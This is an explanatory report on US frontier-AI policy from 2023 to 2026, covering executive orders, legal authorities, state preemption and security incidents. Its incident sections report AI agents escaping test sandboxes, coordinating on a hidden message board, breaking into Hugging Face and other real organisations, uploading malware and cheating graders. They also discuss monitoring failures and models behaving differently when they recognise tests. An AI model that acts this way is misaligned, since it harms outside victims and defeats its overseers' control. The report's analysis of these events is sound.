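# Has advancing frontier AI moved the United States away from deregulation?

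## What the question asks and who makes US AI policy

US policy on frontier AI consists of the presidential orders, agency decisions and laws that govern how companies build and release the most capable AI models. A few American companies, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most of these models. Congress has passed no statute that sets safety duties for these companies, so federal policy has come almost entirely from the president and the agencies. It can change quickly because a president can revoke an order at any time.

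Donald Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 AI safety order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office (see the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* in Counsel Stack's online copy of the federal code). Biden's order had required developers of large models to report their training runs, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Three days later Trump signed a new order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made global AI dominance the national goal and described the earlier policies as barriers to innovation. The word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of Biden's order. The new order directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new goal.

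### Two questions that need separate answers

The question has two factual parts: whether the administration has moved federal policy away from that position, and whether the growing capability of the models caused the change. Deciding whether regulation is now better than no regulation is a separate matter that requires weighing harms against benefits. People often confuse the two by treating a government's change of mind as proof that the danger was real.

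A move towards regulation does not by itself show that the case for regulation has grown stronger, because governments tighten rules for many reasons. The Week's *AI*, a digest of press commentary from the spring of 2026, relayed three explanations for the White House's turn towards oversight. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed security officials with its hacking ability, other countries had begun to write AI rules, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had argued the industry's case as Trump's AI adviser, had lost that post in March. If the loss of Sacks was the main cause, then policy changed even though the case for regulation had not. Serious harms can also go unregulated for a long time, as when American refiners put lead in petrol for half a century before the government acted. And a government can react to a real danger with a bad rule that holds up harmless products and costs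 more than it saves.

### Three terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops being one when better models arrive. Trump's June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the narrower term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A frontier model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside the order.

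The *deregulatory stance* is the policy of removing federal AI rules, opposing new ones and discouraging state ones, so that development goes faster.

The *cost of no regulation* is the expected harm that a rule would have prevented, counting both its likelihood and its size. Suppose a haulage firm skips a $400 brake service on a truck, which adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million crash (the numbers are invented). The expected harm is $1,000, and other people on the road bear most of it. If a compulsory service would remove only half of the added risk, the cost of having no such rule is $500. That is more than the $400 service, so the rule is worth having even though almost none of the trucks would have crashed without it. Similarly, when a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm, not the developer.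 But nobody has a reliable figure for how much frontier models add to the probability of such harm.

### Degrees of government control

Governments have many options between leaving an industry alone and requiring permission for each product. The American debate on AI covers five degrees of regulation, each with a familiar counterpart outside AI.

| Degree of control | What it means | An example outside AI |
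|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | A company makes a public promise that no law enforces | An airline promises to halve its emissions by 2035 |
| Voluntary pre-release testing | Government or outside experts examine a product before general release, with the company's consent | Developers of genetically engineered crops consult the Food and Drug Administration before selling them as food |
| Ad hoc restriction | The government asks or orders a company to hold back one particular product, without a general rule | A president blocks one foreign investor's purchase of one American chip company |
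| Binding duty | The law obliges every developer in a defined class to do something, with penalties for breach | Every carmaker must fit seat belts |
| Licensing | No company may release a product, or even develop it, without government permission | No company may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it |

A shift in the federal stance means movement along this list, in either direction. Cars and drugs illustrate the difference between the last two entries. A carmaker can start selling once it certifies that its own cars meet federal standards, while a drug company has to wait for federal approval.

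The list is ordered by how far the government binds the industry as a whole, not by how much it affects any one company. A yearly reporting requirement binds every company but may cost little, while an ad hoc restriction on a single company can take its best product off the market overnight.

Some critics think that the lower degrees can add up to the highest. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the administration now sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets early access and when the public can use them. Its main evidence was that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Developers can still legally turn down such a request,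 whereas under licensing it would be illegal to release a model without permission. But a company that has just watched a rival lose two products may not feel free to refuse. Outsiders cannot easily check how close practice is to licensing, since the administration had still not published its voluntary testing framework by mid-October, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*.

### What a president can order

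An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to his own officials. It has legal force only where it draws on a power that the Constitution gives the president or Congress has delegated to him (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). The leading case dates from 1952, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off the effects of a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution supported it. Courts still use the scale that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authorization and weakest when he acts against its will. When Congress has been silent, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight".

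The president's legal authority to require testing of AI models looks uncertain at best. In May 2026, while the White House was considering a review system, Ball and Frazier examined the likely national security statutes in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) and found no clear basis for forcing companies to submit their models.

The June order stays within these limits. It imposes duties only on officials and agencies. Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Another clause bars reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress saw a "stark contradiction" between this clause and the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic ten days later. The two may have conflicted as policy, but they did not conflict in law, because the clause limits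 only its own section and a standard provision in the order preserves the powers agencies already hold by statute.

A president has more freedom to act when the government is the customer. He can attach conditions to federal contracts if they bear a reasonably close relation to economical and efficient purchasing, a test that courts apply leniently. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memorandum, concluded that courts would probably uphold safety conditions in AI contracts. A company can avoid these conditions by not selling to the government.

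Governing by executive order is faster than ordinary rulemaking but less accountable. When an agency makes a rule in the ordinary way, it publishes a draft, takes comments and can expect lawsuits. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses that process. Richards noted that companies can still challenge an agency's action in carrying out an order, even where they cannot challenge the president directly.

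### What agencies can do under existing law

Export control has turned out to be the strongest policy tool. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends listed goods, software or data abroad. The rules also count showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an "export". The department can impose a license requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private letter, without public rulemaking. It sent one of these "is informed" letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022 to stop sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

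On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using two Anthropic models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer, including those in the United States. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considered the most likely basis to be the 2018 export control law, which allows private letters about activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction, and called the order's breadth unprecedented.

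The export rules generally do not cover software that anyone can freely obtain, and in the 1990s courts struck down limits on publishing encryption code as unconstitutional restraints on speech. It is unsettled whether a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, count as speech. The Institute for Law & AI thought the case for restricting weights was stronger than the case for restricting ordinary code, since no human can read weights. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concluded that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights are public.

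The Defense Production Act, another product of the Korean War, is broader and fits less well. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three active parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritize government contracts. Title III lets the government fund production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains various provisions, including one for voluntary agreements between companies, and the government has also used it to collect information from industry. A typical recent use of the Act was $42 million towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, which Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) covered in October. Because these powers are mainly for getting things made, using them to stop a product would stretch the Act beyond its usual purpose.

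Biden relied on the act for his reporting requirement, and lawyers disagree about whether it gave him that power. The Institute for Law & AI found the published objections legally dubious but conceded that open-ended reporting in peacetime was unusual. Ball and Frazier read the information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains and thought that forcing a company to hand over a model did not fit that purpose. Neither side finds a ready-made licensing power in the act. The closest thing to one is the authority to allocate materials, which has not been used since the Cold War.

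The act's powers may also shrink. Most of the act was due to lapse on September 30, 2026, and a stopgap funding bill extended it only to December 11, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A House committee has voted 41–0 for a five-year renewal that would limit the contract-priority power to declared emergencies and disasters.

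Two other kinds of law apply mostly after harm has occurred, and neither gives officials a say over a model before its release. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In past settlements, the commission has made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. It could in theory treat a careless model release as unfair, one case at a time, but the Institute for Law & AI saw little sign that it wanted to. Criminal law applies to people who use a model to break into a computer, and in the June order Trump told the attorney general to prioritize such cases.

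Two federal bodies do the technical work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the Commerce Department and tests models that companies choose to share. The June order gives it no role, and Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* singled out that omission. The National Security Agency, the military's code-breaking and electronic intelligence service, has the leading role under the order because its director decides which models count as covered.

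### What only Congress can do, and where the states come in

The measures at the upper end of the list need Congress. The Institute for Law & AI asked whether the government could build a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models on existing powers, and concluded, in short, that it could not. A general safety duty with penalties for every frontier developer would also need a statute. Congress can give an existing order a firmer legal basis by ratifying it in law, or cancel the effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated. On the day it lost its two models, Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for legislation setting out a transparent process for doing so. The Center for American Progress similarly wants a temporary power to restrict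 a model, with public disclosure and court review.

States can pass AI laws without federal permission unless valid federal law displaces theirs, which is called preemption. A president cannot preempt state laws just by signing an order. Many headlines in December 2025 suggested that Trump had done so with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) objected, and the text of the order supports the objection. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and asked two regulators to look for grounds for preemption in existing law. He also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which would have been unnecessary if the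 order itself could preempt state laws.

The threat to withhold money is legally weaker than it looks, because the power to put conditions on federal grants comes from Congress. In his first term Trump tried to cut off grants to "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in 2018.

A federal attempt to remove a state law is a shift in the federal stance, though a new state law alone is not. The direction of the shift depends on what replaces the state law. If Congress replaced state duties with an equally strong national one, developers would stay at the same point on the list but have one set of rules to follow instead of several. If Congress preempted the state laws without replacing them, developers would drop back to voluntary pledges and tests, apart from whatever the agencies could still do case by case.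 The December order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

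## Capability tests and incidents: what unregulated frontier AI has been shown to do

Most of the 2026 evidence on the harms of leaving frontier AI unregulated comes from computer security. Developers and outside experts tested how well models could break into computer systems, and some of those tests ended in break-ins at real companies. The developers ran most of the tests, kept the records and decided what to publish, so the public knows little beyond what they chose to disclose.

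### Hacking ability in tests

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it reported at launch could find and exploit security flaws in a very wide range of software without human help. By July, its researchers had also used the model to improve attacks on two cryptographic methods. One result significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a shortened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Neither result affected any system in use.

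METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested the successor model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks shortly before the model's June release. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it completed some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. It still misread subtle instructions at times, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. These software and research tasks provide only indirect evidence about the model's hacking ability.

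OpenAI announced on September 1 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI assigned the rating itself while preparing to sell shares to the public, and a "critical" rating advertises a model's power to investors as well as warning governments about it.

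Tests like these can overstate or understate the danger. Testers often switch off the public version's filters, which makes the model look more dangerous than the product, and a simulated network may lack the security staff who would respond in a real company. But a short test can miss abilities that a determined attacker would draw out with more time and money.

### Help with biological weapons

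The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret than the evidence on hacking, which researchers can test on a simulated network where the result is a clear success or failure. A realistic test of weapon-making would be dangerous, so researchers have to use indirect tests, such as whether a model helps beginners with harmless laboratory work.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers of its own models. A security blogger's commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlighted an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) for chemical and biological dangers. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it concluded in hindsight that the risk of its models helping with known types of weapon had been higher than it had thought, though still no higher than "low".

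The gap is a reason not to rely on a company to check its own safeguards, because an outside auditor might have found the fault sooner. It does not show that anyone sought help with a weapon during those months, or that the model's help would have made a difference. For now, the argument for regulating AI to prevent biological attacks depends more on how bad an attack could be than on any measured change in its likelihood.

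### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps without a person choosing each one. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called this the first publicly known attack of its kind that an autonomous system designed and carried out. The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

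OpenAI described the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit flawed software and retrieve a hidden answer. They worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI ran the models without many of the safeguards its public products have, to find out what they could do. Most of the activity came from a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release.

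Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that got stuck found a software store inside OpenAI's network and used it as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. They used previously unknown security flaws to reach the internet and searched for answers there. On July 10 one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. Over the next few days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

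The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but some had read online that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not. A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

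OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Staff closed the weaknesses they knew of, rebuilt the software store and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI set off the investigation that traced the intrusion to OpenAI's models.

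Better monitoring would probably have prevented the worst of the incident. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI has since calculated that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the software.

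The breach is weak evidence about the products OpenAI sells, because when the company reran ExploitGym with the instructions and controls that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell in some cases by more than a factor of 100. It is much stronger evidence about what a capable model can do without those controls. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable ability soon, and people who download a model can run it without its maker's controls.

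Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, disputed OpenAI's framing of the breach as a "warning shot". He told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the first announcement was public relations first and an admission of fault second. He added that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. If no human intended the attack, criminal law may not apply, which would leave civil liability as the main way to make a developer pay.

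### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covered 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into a total of three real organizations, one of which was hit in four runs. In August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

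Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that Python programmers use. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, whose database the model then entered. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Two of the victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, so other developers may well have caused similar incidents that nobody has looked for.

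In these break-ins, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The immediate cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests. The misunderstanding left the internet connection open, although the instructions told Claude there was none. In July Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

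By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident from various points and edited the evidence the model saw to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was a simulation.

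The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, had a similar incident when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

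On October 9, Anthropic reported a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

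OpenAI's agents and most of Anthropic's did their damage during tests, and two of the models involved were research models that the companies had no plans to release. A rule that governs only release would not have stopped them. A rule that requires more testing could even add to this kind of harm unless it also sets standards for containing the tests. Regulation could have prevented this harm only by requiring isolation, monitoring and incident response inside the laboratories, and those requirements have received less attention than release.

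### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to newer "post-quantum" encryption, which rests on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

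Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the findings are. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. But Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid.

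Official descriptions also differed in tone. On December 2 the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while in a joint statement the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They could both be true if the danger is large but not immediate.

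This finding is a better argument for a duty to report than for restricting AI research. The weaknesses, which affect most people who use the internet, would still be there if the two American companies had not looked, and someone else might have found them first and kept quiet. The companies say they promptly reported what they found to the government, but a third company might not.

### Why METR judged the risk of catastrophe to be low

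None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and Anthropic argued in its August risk report that one was unlikely, though it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company thought that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that it was very unlikely to have missed any that was severe and pervasive. It also expected its safeguards to stop most of the remaining routes to catastrophe. Anthropic acknowledged that each part of this argument could fail. For example, if models recognize tests more often than it believes, their good behavior in tests would be poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

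Three METR researchers examined this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

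The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, without wider access to the company, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use its veto or remove anything, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much fuller access for a second review, of the risk that AI will speed up AI research beyond human control. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

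A low estimate that depends on the models' weakness will not last as the models improve. METR's June test of Mythos 5 makes this more worrying because it could not establish an upper limit on that model's capabilities. The two reviews are a good reason not to adopt emergency measures for the models of July 2026, but a poor reason to leave the next generation alone, since METR did not find that Anthropic could show that a model capable of catastrophic harm was safe.

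### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, argued this in an open letter on August 27. They wrote that AI was already helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up for years, and described a "defenders' window" for making computer systems much more secure (quoted in Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

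Cryptography is the clearest example. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that this is about the best time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is replacing its older encryption and still considering which new schemes to adopt. A flaw that a model finds in a candidate such as HAWK is easy to avoid now, but it would be very expensive once banks and governments depended on the scheme. Green is optimistic only if AI does not undermine all of the hard mathematical problems on which encryption relies.

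The benefit is less certain for ordinary software, because finding a flaw does not fix it. A large software company can repair its product within days, but a hospital or water utility may run old equipment for years and have few people to update it. The same open letter warned that such organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell the AI models or security services they were urging others to use. Still, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) do not sell such products, and they had given a similar timescale in June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

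So the net effect depends largely on who gets the strongest models first and how quickly they can act on what they find. Giving defenders a few months of restricted access could be valuable if they use the time to repair important systems. Delaying wider release for much longer would be less valuable, because attackers may by then have comparable models from elsewhere.

### What the harm has cost in dollars

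There seems to be no credible public estimate of the damage so far. OpenAI and Anthropic described it in terms of servers, records and credentials. The $100 million sometimes mentioned in connection with the Hugging Face breach is the value of the computing resources that the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide for building cyber defenses, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. It does not measure what the breach cost. A proper estimate would include the victims' investigations and repairs, any later misuse of the stolen data, and OpenAI's own losses. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost, so it bore part of the harm itself. That gives it some reason to be more careful even without a new rule.

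Harm that tests have only shown to be possible is harder to measure in dollars. Nobody has reported an attack that used the December cryptographic weaknesses, but companies and governments will now have to replace their encryption sooner than they had planned. They would have faced much of that expense anyway in preparing for quantum computers. The price of bitcoin, whose security depends on older cryptography, moved with the announcements, but such swings mostly shift money between buyers and sellers and reflect rumor as well as evidence.

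The largest harms, such as an attack that shuts down many hospitals, a biological weapon or a model that escapes human control, are still inferred from what models can do in tests and how they behaved in smaller incidents. To weigh these harms, an analyst would need to know how likely each one is and how much a particular rule would reduce that likelihood. A warning that attacks are "months" away provides neither number, and METR's "low" could mean probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more.

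## What the White House wrote and said, 2023 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Trump have issued about a dozen official texts on frontier AI since 2023. Only one imposed a legal duty on developers as a class, and Biden signed it almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. He asked more of developers in his 2026 texts than in his 2025 texts, but developers are not legally required to comply.

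### Biden's pledges and reporting duty

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary safety pledges at the White House. They agreed, among other things, to test their models before release and to let outsiders take part in the testing. The White House's fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, presented the pledges as a step towards an executive order and legislation.

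Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on October 30, 2023. According to its text on GovInfo, the federal government's document site, the order was very long and covered subjects from civil rights to immigration, but it required little of frontier developers. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring the reports on training and safety tests from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a very large general-purpose model. The company also had to report who held the model's weights and how it protected them. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

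Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the order used numerical thresholds to define "very large." The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered any cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. It would take longer in practice because real clusters run well below their theoretical speed.

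A developer can work out before training whether a threshold like this applies. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. A small model that was very good at hacking would also have escaped the duty.

The order imposed a binding but light duty on developers. It did not require them to run any tests. Until the government issued testing guidelines, they only had to hand over the results of tests they had already chosen to run, on subjects such as biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not let officials stop a release. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who willfully ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

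Commerce could have learned from a report that a developer's models were good at exploiting software. But the report would not have made the developer isolate its tests, so it probably would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026.

Biden intended to go further. He asked the Department of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating models that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and he told officials to work towards compulsory AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure. He also wanted a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Much of this was unfinished when he left office. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports from developers, but it never completed the rule.

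In October 2024 Biden also signed a national security memorandum that made the US AI Safety Institute the main contact for developers who wanted the government to test their models before release. Voluntary pre-release testing therefore predates the present administration.

### The deregulatory texts of 2025

Trump's revocation ended developers' binding duty to report, and his order of January 23, 2025 (Executive Order 14179) did not replace it. The order gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The revocation immediately left developers with only the voluntary pledges of 2023, which survived because they had never depended on an executive order.

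Vice President J.D. Vance explained the new position to other governments at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled a year later that Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, so his description is a fair guide to how the administration understood the speech. The speech changed no rules, but it is probably the plainest statement of the deregulatory stance by a senior official.

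Much of the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July, is deregulatory. It directed agencies to find and revise or repeal rules that hold back AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funding. But it also called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including the risk that they would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan also called for evaluations of rival countries' models and more research into how models work inside and how to control them.

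One of its measures closely resembles one in Biden's order. Both would require federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

The plan gave instructions only to agencies, so a developer could decline the tests. This was still voluntary pre-release testing, and the White House had adopted it well before Anthropic restricted Mythos. The administration's interest in testing began before June 2026, so its position moved less that year than it would have if that interest had been new.

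### State laws and a proposal for Congress

Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold money from states, and put no duty on any developer. However, it also asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws, according to Miller Johnson's *New Executive Order Promotes Minimally Burdensome Federal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

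If the commission adopted such a standard, it would be the first binding federal duty on AI developers since Trump revoked Biden's. The aim was clearly to displace state laws. JD Supra's *White House Issues Executive Order* noted that the order followed "sweeping" state measures such as California's transparency law for frontier developers. A weak federal standard could replace a stronger state one and leave developers with less to do. It is also doubtful that a communications regulator has the power to set disclosure rules for AI models.

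In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a law setting a single national standard for AI, according to the law firm note *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The recommendations also covered support for creators, free speech, innovation and worker training. The White House advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator and argued that states should not regulate AI development. Recommendations have no legal force, so the framework imposed no control on its own. But it shows that, shortly before Mythos, the administration mostly wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws and did not ask for a safety duty on frontier developers.

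### The order of June 2, 2026

By May the White House was considering a quite different policy, under which new models would be reviewed. Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the review to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. If he meant the comparison literally, he was describing a licensing system.

Trump called off the signing of a draft order on May 21, hours before the ceremony. He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony (The Washington Times, 2026).

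The White House opens Executive Order 14409 by crediting the country's lead in AI partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It then concedes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Ropes & Gray read the order as building on the earlier deregulatory efforts while turning towards cybersecurity and evaluating models before deployment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

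#### Defending computer systems

Most of the order's firm deadlines concern the government's own computers. Section 2 gave officials 30 days to strengthen the defense of military, intelligence and civilian systems. It also ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue directives that bind other federal agencies but not AI companies.

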